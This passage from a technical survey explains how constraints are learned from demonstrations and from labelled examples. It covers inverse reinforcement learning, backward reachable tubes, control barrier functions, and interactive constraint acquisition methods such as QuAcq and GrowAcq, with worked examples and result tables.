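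With only one task, the first player has an incentive to forbid too much. Learning algorithms often include some randomness, so the learner occasionally visits every state it can reach, and the first player gains by forbidding those the expert never visited. In the multi-task version, the constraint must not penalize any of the experts, so a state that one expert visits stays allowed for all tasks. The strength of the penalty can differ between tasks, which avoids the problem, also shown by Lindner and colleagues, that a single fixed penalty may not work for every task.

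### Is it just inverse reinforcement learning?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual approach is more complicated than necessary. It optimizes three things at once: the constraint function c, a multiplier λ that sets the strength of its penalty, and a policy that maximizes the reward r minus λc. But an observer who can choose c freely can also choose its scale. Making c ten times as large with a multiplier of 1 has the same effect as keeping the original c with a multiplier of 10. The multiplier is therefore redundant, and removing it leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in which the observer knows r and learns the rest of the reward.

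Hugessen and colleagues tested their simpler approach on the benchmark's five simulated robots. The basic version generally had a lower violation rate than the maximum-entropy method, and an improved version also earned more reward. The most helpful change was a penalty for assigning any cost to the experts' behaviour, which should have been safe. The results varied a lot between runs, and the new method also used a different algorithm to train its policies, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that the simpler approach is always better.

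The main reason to learn a constraint rather than a penalty is that a penalty that works in one environment may fail in another. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that correcting the reward takes fewer samples than learning a constraint. But they also find that the corrected reward may not keep a policy safe in a new environment, and that transferring a constraint can largely avoid this problem. In the yard example, a penalty of 10 on the short route is enough to reproduce the demonstrations but not to keep the robot off that route during the flood.

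Lindner and colleagues prove that a reward alone can fail even when the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot may take the short route on at most three trips out of four, and its best policy is to take it exactly that often. A reward that explains this behaviour without a constraint must make the two routes equally good, because otherwise the robot would always take the better one. But then taking the short route every time is also optimal, and it breaks the limit. This doesn't happen in the maximum-entropy model, where randomness is itself rewarded and the robot has only one best policy.

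Hugessen and colleagues address the problem of new environments by letting the observer learn the function as a penalty but use it as a constraint in the next task, with a new multiplier. During the flood, the observer would raise the penalty on the short route until the robot stopped using it. The two sides are therefore partly addressing different questions, since a penalty kept at its old size is unsafe, but the function behind it may still identify the right states.

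According to the survey, finding the new multiplier still means solving a constrained problem, so the simpler method may not save much work. Treating a penalty as a constraint can also forbid too much. Suppose training left a tiny penalty on a harmless path that nobody used. That penalty would hardly affect the original task, but if the observer raises every penalty until the robot avoids all the penalized places, the path becomes forbidden too.

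## Forbidden states and states from which failure is inevitable

The states that a learned constraint forbids determine whether it will keep a different robot safe. The *failure set* contains the states in which the robot has already failed, for example by touching a wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and every other state from which the robot can no longer avoid failing. Competent demonstrators stay out of the whole tube, so their trajectories can't show which of its states belong to the failure set.

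Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall and can brake but not steer. At speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate of a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If it is closer than that, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

| Speed | Doomed distance, braking at 5 m/s² | Doomed distance, braking at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Under 10 m | Under 5 m |
| 20 m/s | Under 40 m | Under 20 m |
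| 30 m/s | Under 90 m | Under 45 m |

The failure set is the same for both cars, but a constraint learned from the car with weak brakes is too strict for the one with strong brakes. Suppose the strong-braked car is travelling at its top speed of 20 m/s and has to stop at a wall 100 metres away. It can stop there in 6 seconds, but needs 7 if it has to obey the constraint learned from the weak-braked car. Applying the strong-braked car's constraint to the weak-braked car is dangerous, because it allows 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall, where the weak-braked car would hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking.

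A state belongs to the tube if the worst possible disturbance would make failure unavoidable. If ice could reduce the weak brakes' deceleration to 4 m/s², the tube at 20 m/s would extend to 50 metres, although the car needs only 40 metres to stop on a dry road.

### Why learners find the tube

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Mohamad Qadri and colleagues first prove that a decision maker has the same best policies whether it must avoid the failure set or the whole tube. A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, because failure would follow, and one that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. The demonstrations are therefore the same whether the constraint forbids only hitting a wall, forbids every state from which it is too late to stop, or forbids hitting the wall and just some of those states.

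The demonstrations therefore don't favour the tube. It comes from the way the learning procedure treats states that the demonstrator never visits. Qadri and colleagues analyse an ideal version of the first round of Kim and colleagues' game, in which the learner has no constraint yet. Both the learner and the demonstrator value randomness as well as reward. The learner therefore visits every state at least occasionally, and the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube. A perfect classifier then gives each state s the score

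c(s) = ln(learner's share of time in s / demonstrator's share of time in s).

If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator spends 1%, the score is 0.69. The score is infinite everywhere inside the tube, because the demonstrator spends no time there, and finite everywhere else.

The weakest assumption is that the demonstrator visits every safe state, because a safe state that it never visits also gets an infinite score. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice. Combining demonstrations of many tasks helps. The proof also assumes that demonstrators allow for the worst disturbance. A driver who has never encountered ice might often be going 20 m/s at 45 metres and stop safely, and the classifier would then treat part of the tube as safe.

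Methods that calculate what the robot could have done don't have to return the tube of states from which failure is inevitable. If a trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the robot's objective passes through a state where collision is inevitable and then hits a wall, Chou and colleagues can't tell from that trajectory alone whether the state or the wall is forbidden. But they prove that every state they certify as unsafe is in the failure set, provided that every grid cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe and that trajectories don't skip cells between time steps.

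Zhang and colleagues have a similar safeguard for the short action sequences they compare. In their proof, a sequence that ends in a doomed state has a value of minus infinity, so it can't beat the demonstration just by driving fast towards a wall. Any sequence that does beat it must contain a violation. In practice, they estimate these values from demonstrations, which contain no doomed states. They also train the network on the average score along the whole sequence, so the network may also mark the states leading up to a violation.

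### A car that can barely stop

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its forward speed by up to 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9 and overcome a head-on push. A less agile version turned more slowly and could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at no more than 0.1 and had to turn away early.

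The researchers trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on the demonstrations and separately calculated the true tubes. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each car's learned set looked much like its tube. The paper gives accuracy scores but labels them as a comparison with the failure set, so the evidence that the learned sets match the tubes is mostly visual. The researchers attribute the errors to the demonstrations' limited coverage.

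For a sufficiently agile robot, the tube is hardly larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues think this is why earlier work, which often used agile robots, gave the impression that learners recover the failure set. It may also help explain why Anwar and colleagues could transfer a position limit from one simulated robot to two others. If a robot can stop almost immediately, its speed makes few additional states forbidden.

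### Same robot, different robot

The tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable, is more useful than the forbidden states alone for learning a new policy for the same robot. A learner given only the wall's position has to crash to find out that it should have braked 40 metres earlier, while one given the tube can detect the danger at that distance. Qadri and colleagues therefore expect policy search to need fewer samples with the tube, though they didn't measure this.

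Their result also offers a way to estimate a tube without knowing the failure set. The standard calculation needs that set and becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. They used 200 grid points per dimension, so a three-dimensional grid has 8 million points and a six-dimensional one would have 64 trillion.

A tube learned from one robot may be the wrong set for another. Qadri and colleagues consider transfers between three cars of different agility, assuming that the new policy plans ahead so that the car never enters the learned set. A constraint learned from a less agile car makes a more agile car's policy too cautious, as in the braking example. Sometimes no policy can satisfy the constraint. For example, a car with strong brakes that starts 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is already inside the weak-braked car's tube.

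Planning ahead removes the danger in the other direction. If the weak-braked car must never enter the strong-braked car's tube, it has to start braking at 40 metres, because any later it would enter the tube before it could stop. The danger remains for a robot that only checks whether its present state is allowed, because at 30 metres the state is still allowed even though it is too late to stop outside the tube.

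Qadri and colleagues also conclude that moving a constraint from the moderately agile car to the least agile one makes the policy too cautious. This doesn't follow if, as they assume, the moderately agile car's tube lies inside the least agile car's. To stay safe, the least agile car must already avoid its own tube, and therefore the smaller one inside it, so the learned constraint rules out nothing it could safely do.

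Yue and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. They prove that a learned hard constraint still prevents any violation that it must rule out in both the old and new environments, but this guarantee doesn't cover states that are dangerous only in the new environment. They also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one when the true constraint stays the same. The bound grows with the difference in dynamics and the error in the learned constraint.

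In the main tests, robots moved around a grid and took a random action 5% of the time in the old environment and 10% in the new one. The policies that used learned constraints became safe and earned about as much reward as the experts. But the robots had no momentum, so the tests included nothing like the braking problem.

A constraint may transfer better if the learner limits which features it can depend on, and Qadri and colleagues suggest using features that don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose the car's constraint can depend on position but not on speed. Some demonstrators will have driven slowly right up to the wall, so the learner has to treat every position short of the wall as safe and forbid only the wall. But such a constraint can't represent a real speed limit.

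*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) separates the reward for a task from a residual penalty that should apply to other tasks too, then reuses the penalty for objects with different dynamic properties. The evaluation used 6,000 simulated environments that involved wiping, carrying trays and following walls.

### Learning a barrier function

A *control barrier function* B has a sign that marks the states from which a system can stay safe. It is zero or positive in those states and negative elsewhere. In each safe state, some available action must satisfy

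dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. B can fall while it is large, but has to stop falling when it reaches zero.

For the car with weak brakes, one such function is B = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall. With α(B) = B, a driver doing 20 m/s doesn't have to brake 60 metres from the wall, but must slow by at least 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres and by the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. A *safety filter* enforces this condition while changing a controller's commands as little as possible.

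A neural network can learn a barrier function from states labelled safe or unsafe, but states from which failure is inevitable must also be labelled unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses Qadri and colleagues' theorem to get these labels from demonstrations. The backward reachable tube is the right set to learn here because the safety filter will run on the same robot.

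They assume that they know the dynamics and have a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety. They learn a constraint from the differences between the expert's states and the learner's, use it to label new simulated trajectories, and train the barrier function on those labels. They compared this with training on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each cell gives the collision rate and then the success rate:

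| System | Learned labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% | 0%, 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% | 5.0%, 95.0% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% | 69.3%, 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% | 75.0%, 0% |

Yang and Sibai describe their results as comparable to those with true labels. That is reasonable for the first three systems but not for the quadrotor, which crashed about 11 times as often as it did with true labels. A shortcut that speeds up training caused part of this gap, and without the shortcut the collision rate was 9.3%. The demonstrations also suited the method, because the experts used barrier functions.

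The results depend heavily on the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe. The researchers suggest using validation data to choose it, but that requires someone who can recognize a failure.

Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the learned set is too conservative when the demonstrations cover too few states. In the first test, the demonstrations stayed fairly close to the obstacle, so the learned constraint also marked empty space further away as unsafe. The learned set also becomes too conservative when an expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, much as cautious demonstrators lead a learner to infer obstacles that don't exist.

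*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) needs only the demonstrator's states, not the actions. It trains the barrier function while the robot practises, treating the demonstrator's states as safe and the robot's own as unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the robot improves. In a simulation without obstacles, the function drew a boundary around the demonstrated path, so a negative value may mean that a state is unfamiliar rather than dangerous. The researchers still report fewer collisions in simulated navigation, and they tested a real robot among obstacle arrangements it hadn't met in training.

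### Separating the wall from the brakes

An observer who knows how a safety filter works may be able to infer the failure set from its corrections. Suppose the car with weak brakes uses the barrier function above, and the observer knows that its driver wants to stay at 20 m/s. If the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², B must be 10, so the wall must be 50 metres ahead. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to let robots infer constraints from each other's actions without a communication channel. They prove that their method converges, give sufficient conditions for inferring the constraints, and test the method on four-legged robots.

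If the filter is unknown, demonstrations from several robots could help. Qadri and colleagues propose learning one constraint for each kind of dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. Nobody seems to have published a test of this yet.

With the two cars, the combined constraint at 20 m/s would cover the last 20 metres before the wall, which is the strong-braked car's tube. Adding cars with worse brakes wouldn't shrink it. Robots with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that steers well, would help more because their failure becomes inevitable in different states.

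Observing systems with different dynamics would also help to separate physical limits from rules. If the weak-braked car never does 20 m/s within 40 metres of the wall, the reason may be its brakes or a rule about driving near walls. If the strong-braked car keeps the same distance at that speed, a rule becomes more likely.

Keeping only the shared states would also remove phantom obstacles that appear in only some of the learned constraints. But it would leave a hole in a real obstacle wherever even one constraint had missed it. If five learned constraints each independently missed 5% of an obstacle, the combined constraint would miss about 23%.

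## Learning constraints from examples and yes-or-no questions

If the decision maker is a person, an observer may be able to ask whether an option is possible instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Constraint acquisition*, a branch of AI research, learns constraints from options that someone has labelled as solutions or non-solutions. The learner has no objective function to infer, so it doesn't have to determine whether an unchosen option was impossible or just unattractive. The usual aim is to help people who can recognize a good timetable or roster but can't write its rules in a form that a computer can use.

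### Candidates and the version space

Suppose a school secretary has to schedule four exams in four time slots. Every two exams have some students in common, so all four need different slots, but the learner isn't told this. It is given only the *variables*, the exams' slots x₁ to x₄, and their *domains*, the values they can take (1 to 4). An assignment such as (1,1,2,3) puts the first two exams in slot 1 and the others in slots 2 and 3.

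The learner also needs a set of candidate constraints, which researchers call the *bias*. A common bias allows six relations between every two variables: =, ≠, <, >, ≤ and ≥. Four exams make six pairs, so there are 36 candidates. The *target network* is the set of constraints that describes the true problem, in this case "not equal" for all six pairs. The *version space* contains every model that can be built from the candidates and agrees with all the labels so far.

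The learner can delete every candidate that a solution violates, because a real constraint can't exclude a solution. If the secretary accepts (1,2,3,4), the learner can delete =, > and ≥ for every pair, which removes 18 candidates. If the secretary also accepts (4,3,2,1), the learner can delete < and ≤ as well. Only the six "not equal" candidates remain, and each could be real or not, so the version space has 2⁶ = 64 models.

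A non-solution shows only that at least one of the candidates it violates is real. If the secretary rejects (1,1,1,2), at least one pair of the first three exams must clash, but it could be any pair. This excludes the 8 models with no constraint among those exams and leaves 56. Rejecting (1,1,2,3) is more informative. The only remaining candidate it violates is x₁ ≠ x₂, so that constraint must be real, which leaves 32 models.

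CONACQ, an early method, represents the version space as a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each candidate constraint. When an example is a solution, the variables for all the candidates it violates are set to false. When an example is a non-solution, the formula gains the condition that at least one of the variables for the candidates it violates is true. A standard logic solver can then find models that fit the examples.

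ModelSeeker learns constraints from solutions alone. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2021) describes how it arranges each solution as a grid and searches a catalogue of *global constraints*, which apply to whole groups of variables. If no row repeats a number in any example, it proposes "all different" for each row. It ranks its proposals, and the user chooses among them. ModelSeeker can learn Sudoku from a handful of solved puzzles, but it relies on the problem having a regular layout.

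### Why partial questions help

A learner can often make faster progress by choosing the assignments itself. A later version of CONACQ did this with *membership queries*, which ask the user whether a complete assignment is a solution.

The number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose the unknown constraints are the correct digits of a lock with four dials. Someone who can test only complete combinations may hear "no" 9,999 times, because each failure rules out just one combination. A fifth dial would raise this to 99,999. If they could ask about one dial at a time, they would need at most nine questions per dial, or 36 in total for the four-dial lock.

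Bessiere and colleagues' method, QuAcq, therefore uses *partial queries*, which give values to only some of the variables. A "yes" means that these values break no constraint, even if no full solution contains them. If there were only three slots for the four exams, the secretary should still accept (1,2,3,·), although no slot would be left for the fourth exam. If users also had to check that a full solution existed, they might have to solve a hard problem to answer a single question.

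### How QuAcq finds a constraint

QuAcq looks for an assignment that satisfies every constraint it has learned but violates at least one remaining candidate. If the user accepts the assignment, QuAcq deletes all the candidates it violates. If the user rejects it, QuAcq finds a constraint responsible by identifying first the variables involved and then the relation between them. When no such assignment exists, the remaining candidates all follow from the learned constraints, and QuAcq stops.

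Suppose QuAcq starts with all 36 candidates and the secretary rejects (1,1,2,3). QuAcq drops the last two exams and asks about (1,1,·,·). The secretary says no again, so the first two exams alone violate a constraint. No candidate applies to a single exam, so the constraint must involve both.

QuAcq then has to find the relation between x₁ and x₂. The rejection of (1,1) is consistent with ≠, < or >. QuAcq asks about (1,2), and the secretary's "yes" rules out >. It then asks about (2,1), and another "yes" rules out <, leaving only x₁ ≠ x₂.

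The next rejected assignment might be (1,2,1,3), which satisfies the rule QuAcq has already learned for the first two exams. QuAcq's next query, (1,2,1,·), gets a "no", so the clash involves the third exam and doesn't need the fourth. The query after that, (1,·,1,·), also gets a "no", so the second exam isn't needed either and the clash is between the first and third.

With more variables, QuAcq repeatedly splits those still in doubt into halves. Bessiere and colleagues prove that this takes at most about 2s·log₂ n questions for a constraint on s variables in an assignment of n variables. A rule about two cells of an 81-cell Sudoku would take at most about 25 questions.

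### How many questions it takes in total

For m real constraints, n variables and b candidates, the total number of questions grows at most in proportion to

m·log n + b.

The logarithm comes from the questions needed to locate each constraint. The b appears because every "yes" deletes at least one candidate, except for a few questions about each relation.

Every method needs many questions in the worst case. Suppose the only possible relation is ≠, each variable has at least three values, and the n variables are split into two equal groups. Each of the n²/4 pairs with one variable from each group may or may not have a constraint, so there are at least 2^(n²/4) different models. Since k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ models, the learner needs at least n²/4 answers, or 1,600 for 80 variables. QuAcq's worst case grows in proportion to n²·log n, which is a logarithmic factor worse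 than the best possible method. If equality is the only relation, it grows in proportion to n·log n, and no method can improve on that rate.

Bessiere and colleagues tested QuAcq with a program that answered in place of a user:

| Problem | Variables | Candidates | Real constraints | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdey (logic puzzle) | 12 | 396 | 27 | 179 |
| Zebra (logic puzzle) | 25 | 2,700 | 64 | 561 |
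| Random network | 50 | 7,350 | 122 | 1,065 |
| Radio frequencies | 50 | 12,250 | 125 | 1,168 |
| Sudoku | 81 | 19,440 | 810 | 6,942 |

QuAcq asked far fewer questions than there were candidate constraints, but that comparison overstates its savings. For any two variables, asking about (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) is enough to decide among all six relations. Doing this for every pair would take 3,675 questions for the random network and 9,720 for Sudoku. QuAcq asked 71% fewer questions than this for the random network, but only 29% fewer for Sudoku. Its Sudoku questions were also harder to answer, because they covered an average of 21 or 22 cells instead of two.

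Users can answer far fewer questions if they first state the rules they already know. When QuAcq started with 50 of the Zebra puzzle's 64 constraints, it needed 199 questions instead of 561.

### Asking fewer questions

The assignment (1,1,1,2) breaks three constraints, but when the secretary rejects it, QuAcq learns only one of them before moving on. MultiAcq finds all three, but the number of questions it needs per constraint grows in proportion to the number of variables. Tsouros and Stergiou (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, combined the two methods in MQuAcq, which finds every violated constraint with a logarithmic number of questions for each. They also worked on reducing the waiting time, because QuAcq could take more than half an hour to generate one question near the end of a Sudoku.

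Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, reduced the waiting time further with GrowAcq. It starts with a few variables and adds one at a time, considering only the candidate constraints that involve the new variable. In the exam example, it would learn the rules for the first two exams before considering the third.

They also changed how the learner chooses its questions. If the user accepts an assignment that violates many candidates, the learner can discard them all at once. But if the user rejects it, the learner has to search for a real constraint among them. The guided version estimates how likely each candidate is to be real from how often candidates with the same relation have turned out to be real. If a quarter of the "not equal" candidates have been real, testing them separately should take about four questions to find the next real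 one. Searching among 81 variables takes about six, so the guided version tests them separately.

The table gives the number of questions for each version, with MQuAcq-2, a successor of MQuAcq, as the baseline:

| Problem | MQuAcq-2 | GrowAcq | Guided GrowAcq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 6,458 | 5,863 | 3,963 |
| Murder (logic puzzle) | 370 | 357 | 250 |
| Random network | 5,708 | 4,804 | 4,820 |
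| Golomb ruler | 233 | 270 | 100 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 590 | 786 | 776 |

GrowAcq needed more questions for job-shop scheduling because few of the candidate constraints were actually part of the problem. Many of its small early problems contained no constraints, but it still had to ask questions to rule out their candidates. On a larger scheduling problem with about a million candidates, GrowAcq cut the longest wait for a question from 5.7 hours to 7 seconds, although it raised the number of questions from 8,012 to 10,309.

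Counting relations misses patterns such as "cells in the same row differ". In *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) trained classifiers on the candidate constraints the learner had already accepted or deleted. The features included the relation and whether the variables shared a row or column. The best classifier, a random forest, reduced the number of questions by an average of 52% compared with unguided GrowAcq on problems with some structure. Using the forest's predictions at every stage of the search raised the largest reduction from 70% to 72%. The classifier didn't help on the random network, which had no pattern to learn.

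These are large improvements, but they may not be enough for human users. At ten seconds per answer, the 3,963 questions for Jigsaw Sudoku would take 11 hours.

### When the real rule isn't a candidate

All these methods assume that the candidates include the real constraints. Suppose the first two exams need a free slot between them, which none of the six relations can express. The secretary rejects (1,1) and then (1,2). The only candidate that forbids both is x₁ > x₂, so QuAcq adopts it. The learned model then allows (2,1), which is too close, and forbids (1,3), which is fine. If QuAcq had asked about (1,3) and (3,1) instead, it would have adopted x₁ ≠ x₂.

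The mistake can also cause others. If QuAcq later proposes (2,1,3,4), the secretary will reject it because the first two exams are still too close. But QuAcq treats the rule for those exams as settled, so it looks for the cause elsewhere and may wrongly add a constraint between the second and third exams.

The first version of QuAcq could sometimes detect that no model fitted the answers. Bessiere and colleagues' newer version assumes that the candidate set contains the true constraints, and always returns a model. If that assumption is false, a user would have to check the finished model on new cases to find the error. Adding relations to the candidate set makes this failure less likely but usually increases the number of questions.

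### Wrong answers

The methods also assume that the user never makes a mistake. If the secretary accepts (1,1,2,3) by mistake at the start, QuAcq deletes 18 candidates, including the real constraint x₁ ≠ x₂. It never tests a deleted candidate again, so it can't correct the error later. A mistaken "no" can make it learn a constraint that doesn't exist. The secretary might also reject a valid timetable because a better one is available, as an oncologist might do with a radiotherapy plan.

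Some methods that learn from a fixed set of examples can tolerate wrong labels. Tsouros and colleagues mention SeqAcq, which uses statistical tests, and BayesAcq, which trains a simple probabilistic classifier and derives constraints from it. In both of their 2023 papers, they left handling wrong answers in interactive learning to future work.

Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, replace the user with a neural network, which can answer thousands of questions but is sometimes wrong. A simple learner called FastCA tests one candidate constraint at a time by querying the network on values that violate it. FastCA needs more questions than QuAcq but takes almost no time to choose them. A wrong answer also does less damage because it doesn't misdirect the rest of the search. A wrong "yes" deletes only the candidate being tested,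 and a wrong "no" may add one false constraint.

Sudoku has 19,440 candidate constraints, of which only 810 are real. With up to one question per candidate, even a network that was wrong 1% of the time could make nearly 200 mistakes.

Belmecheri and colleagues trained the network in three ways. Trained on 5,000 solutions and 5,000 non-solutions for each problem, it was excellent at classifying complete assignments. Trained on a mixture of complete and partial assignments, it did worse on job-shop scheduling and the Zebra puzzle. It did well on partial assignments when trained on examples of allowed and forbidden values for each real constraint. This third method requires knowing which variables the constraints connect, which is much of what the learner is supposed to find out. The full solutions also came from a solver that already had the true constraints. The network would be most useful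 to an organization with many old solutions and no written rules.

### Rules that hold by coincidence

An organization with only a few old solutions may not have enough examples to distinguish rules from coincidences. If two unrelated exams are each equally likely to be in any of nine slots, they will be in different slots in all of five example timetables about 55% of the time. A learner that sees only those timetables can't tell whether a rule keeps the exams apart.

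*Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees two solved 4×4 Sudokus. If the main diagonal happens to have no repeated numbers in either grid, the learner may add a rule that numbers on the diagonal can never repeat.

Their method starts by collecting global constraints that hold in all the examples, then tries to disprove each one. To test the diagonal rule, it would look for a grid that follows all the other proposed rules but repeats a number on the diagonal. If the user accepts the grid, the rule is false. If the user rejects it, that counts as evidence for the rule, and the method may test it again. When a rule fails, the method tries the same rule on a smaller group of variables, in case the learner had included one variable too many. Finally, it uses MQuAcq-2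 to find any remaining constraints between pairs of variables.

The researchers compared this with a version that skipped the checking and treated every proposed global constraint as real. Both started from five solutions:

| Problem | Correct solutions accepted, without checking | Questions, without checking | Correct solutions accepted, with checking | Questions, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
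| Sudoku | 82% | 450 | 100% | 808 |
| Football scheduling | 71% | 61 | 100% | 251 |
| Exam timetabling | 64% | 124 | 100% | 172 |
| Cloud computing | 39% | 145 | 100% | 351 |
| Nurse rostering | 33% | 189 | 100% | 275 |

Neither version accepted any wrong solutions in the tests. Coincidental rules make a model too strict, so it resembles an inner bound on the feasible region. The nurse rostering model would never have produced a bad roster, but it would have rejected two-thirds of the good ones.

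The exact figures for the version without checking are uncertain, because another set of results in the paper gives 11% for cloud computing and 24% for nurse rostering with five examples. Each percentage also comes from a sample of 100 solutions, so a score of 100% doesn't prove that the model is exactly right. More examples helped the unchecked version, but even with 50 it accepted only 85% of the correct nurse rosters.

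Checking also takes far fewer questions than learning everything from questions. Balafas and colleagues' method used 808 questions for Sudoku, while they cite an earlier result in which MQuAcq-2 needed 6,672 to learn it from scratch.

### One model for many sizes

A model of four exams is of little use to a school that has 40 exams next year. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) extends the ideas of ModelSeeker, which Simonis helped create, to learn models that work for problems of any size.

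The tool first looks for constraints in each example problem separately, using patterns such as "every row", "every column" or "every two different rows". It keeps only those that appear at every size. It then looks for formulas that calculate the numbers in the constraints from the input data.

One test involved tables of zeros and ones for planning experiments. Each row is a treatment and each column is a group that receives k of the v treatments, and every two treatments have to appear together in exactly λ groups. For v = 6, k = 3 and λ = 2, every row of the example tables adds up to 5. For v = 7, k = 3 and λ = 1, every row adds up to 3. By trying combinations of simple functions on these and other sizes, the tool found the general rule:

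row total = λ(v − 1)/(k − 1).

It found a similar formula for the number of columns, and could then write a program to construct tables of new sizes.

Simonis tested the tool on 15 types of problem, including Sudoku, magic squares and warehouse location. It learned all the models in ten minutes on a laptop, and they classified every test case correctly. But the model for one chess puzzle was wrong. The puzzle was to place queens on a board so that none could attack another, with the queens also able to attack along repeated knight's moves. None of the tool's patterns could express that extra rule. By chance, no test case depended on it, so the error appeared only when the tool generated new solutions and most of them were invalid.

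Generating new solutions and asking someone to check them is therefore a better test than classifying a fixed set of examples. The tool also assumes all the labels are correct. Simonis notes that real companies have many tables of data irrelevant to the problem, and that working out which ones matter is a major research challenge.

### Letting people explain

Most people who reject a timetable could say what is wrong with it. If the secretary says that the first two exams clash, QuAcq can skip its search for the variables, and if the secretary names the exact rule, it can skip both searches. Balafas and colleagues describe LLMACQ, which uses a language model to extract the violated constraint from the user's explanation. In their experiments, LLMACQ needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than QuAcq.

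*Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, 2026) proposes using language models to collect constraints from several people at once. Its example is a business park with solar panels, batteries and chargers for electric cars. An assistant would ask drivers what they need and translate their answers into formal constraints. Equipment specifications would supply the physical limits.

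The design separates hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which a scheduler can relax with a penalty. If a driver asks for 90 kWh in a battery that holds 60, a solver would identify the limit that makes this impossible, and the assistant would ask the driver to change the request. If a full charge by 16:00 is possible for one car but not for every car at once, the scheduler would use priorities to decide whose request to relax.

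Bischof and colleagues had not yet built the assistants, so there are no results. The main risk they identify is a translation that is wrong but plausible. If an assistant turned 16:00 into 18:00, the request would still satisfy every physical limit, and the check wouldn't detect the error.

### Labels that include the best option

Since constraints can be hard or soft, a user could label each option as impossible, possible but not the best, or the best available, rather than just answering yes or no. Mohit Kumar and colleagues have studied how to learn mixed-integer programs from such labels, which combine constraint acquisition with inference from decisions.

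Suppose the owner of the furniture workshop labels three tables and one chair, (3,1), as the best plan, (1,3) as possible but not the best, and (4,0) and (3,2) as impossible. If the total number of pieces were the only limit, (4,0) would be possible, and if the number of tables were the only limit, (3,2) would be. The labels therefore rule out both false explanations that fitted the decision (3,1) on its own. A table must also earn more than a chair, since otherwise (1,3) would have been at least as good as (3,1).

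Kumar and colleagues call these *contextual examples*, because a label may be true only under particular conditions. On a day with only two table tops, the best plan at profits of 3 per table and 2 per chair is (2,2), which isn't the best on an ordinary day. If the learner is given the shortage as context, the label is extra evidence about the profits and the other limits, but otherwise it contradicts the labels from ordinary days.

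These labels are harder to give than a yes or no. The owner can check whether (2,1) is possible by counting parts and hours, but has to compare it with every alternative to know whether it is best.
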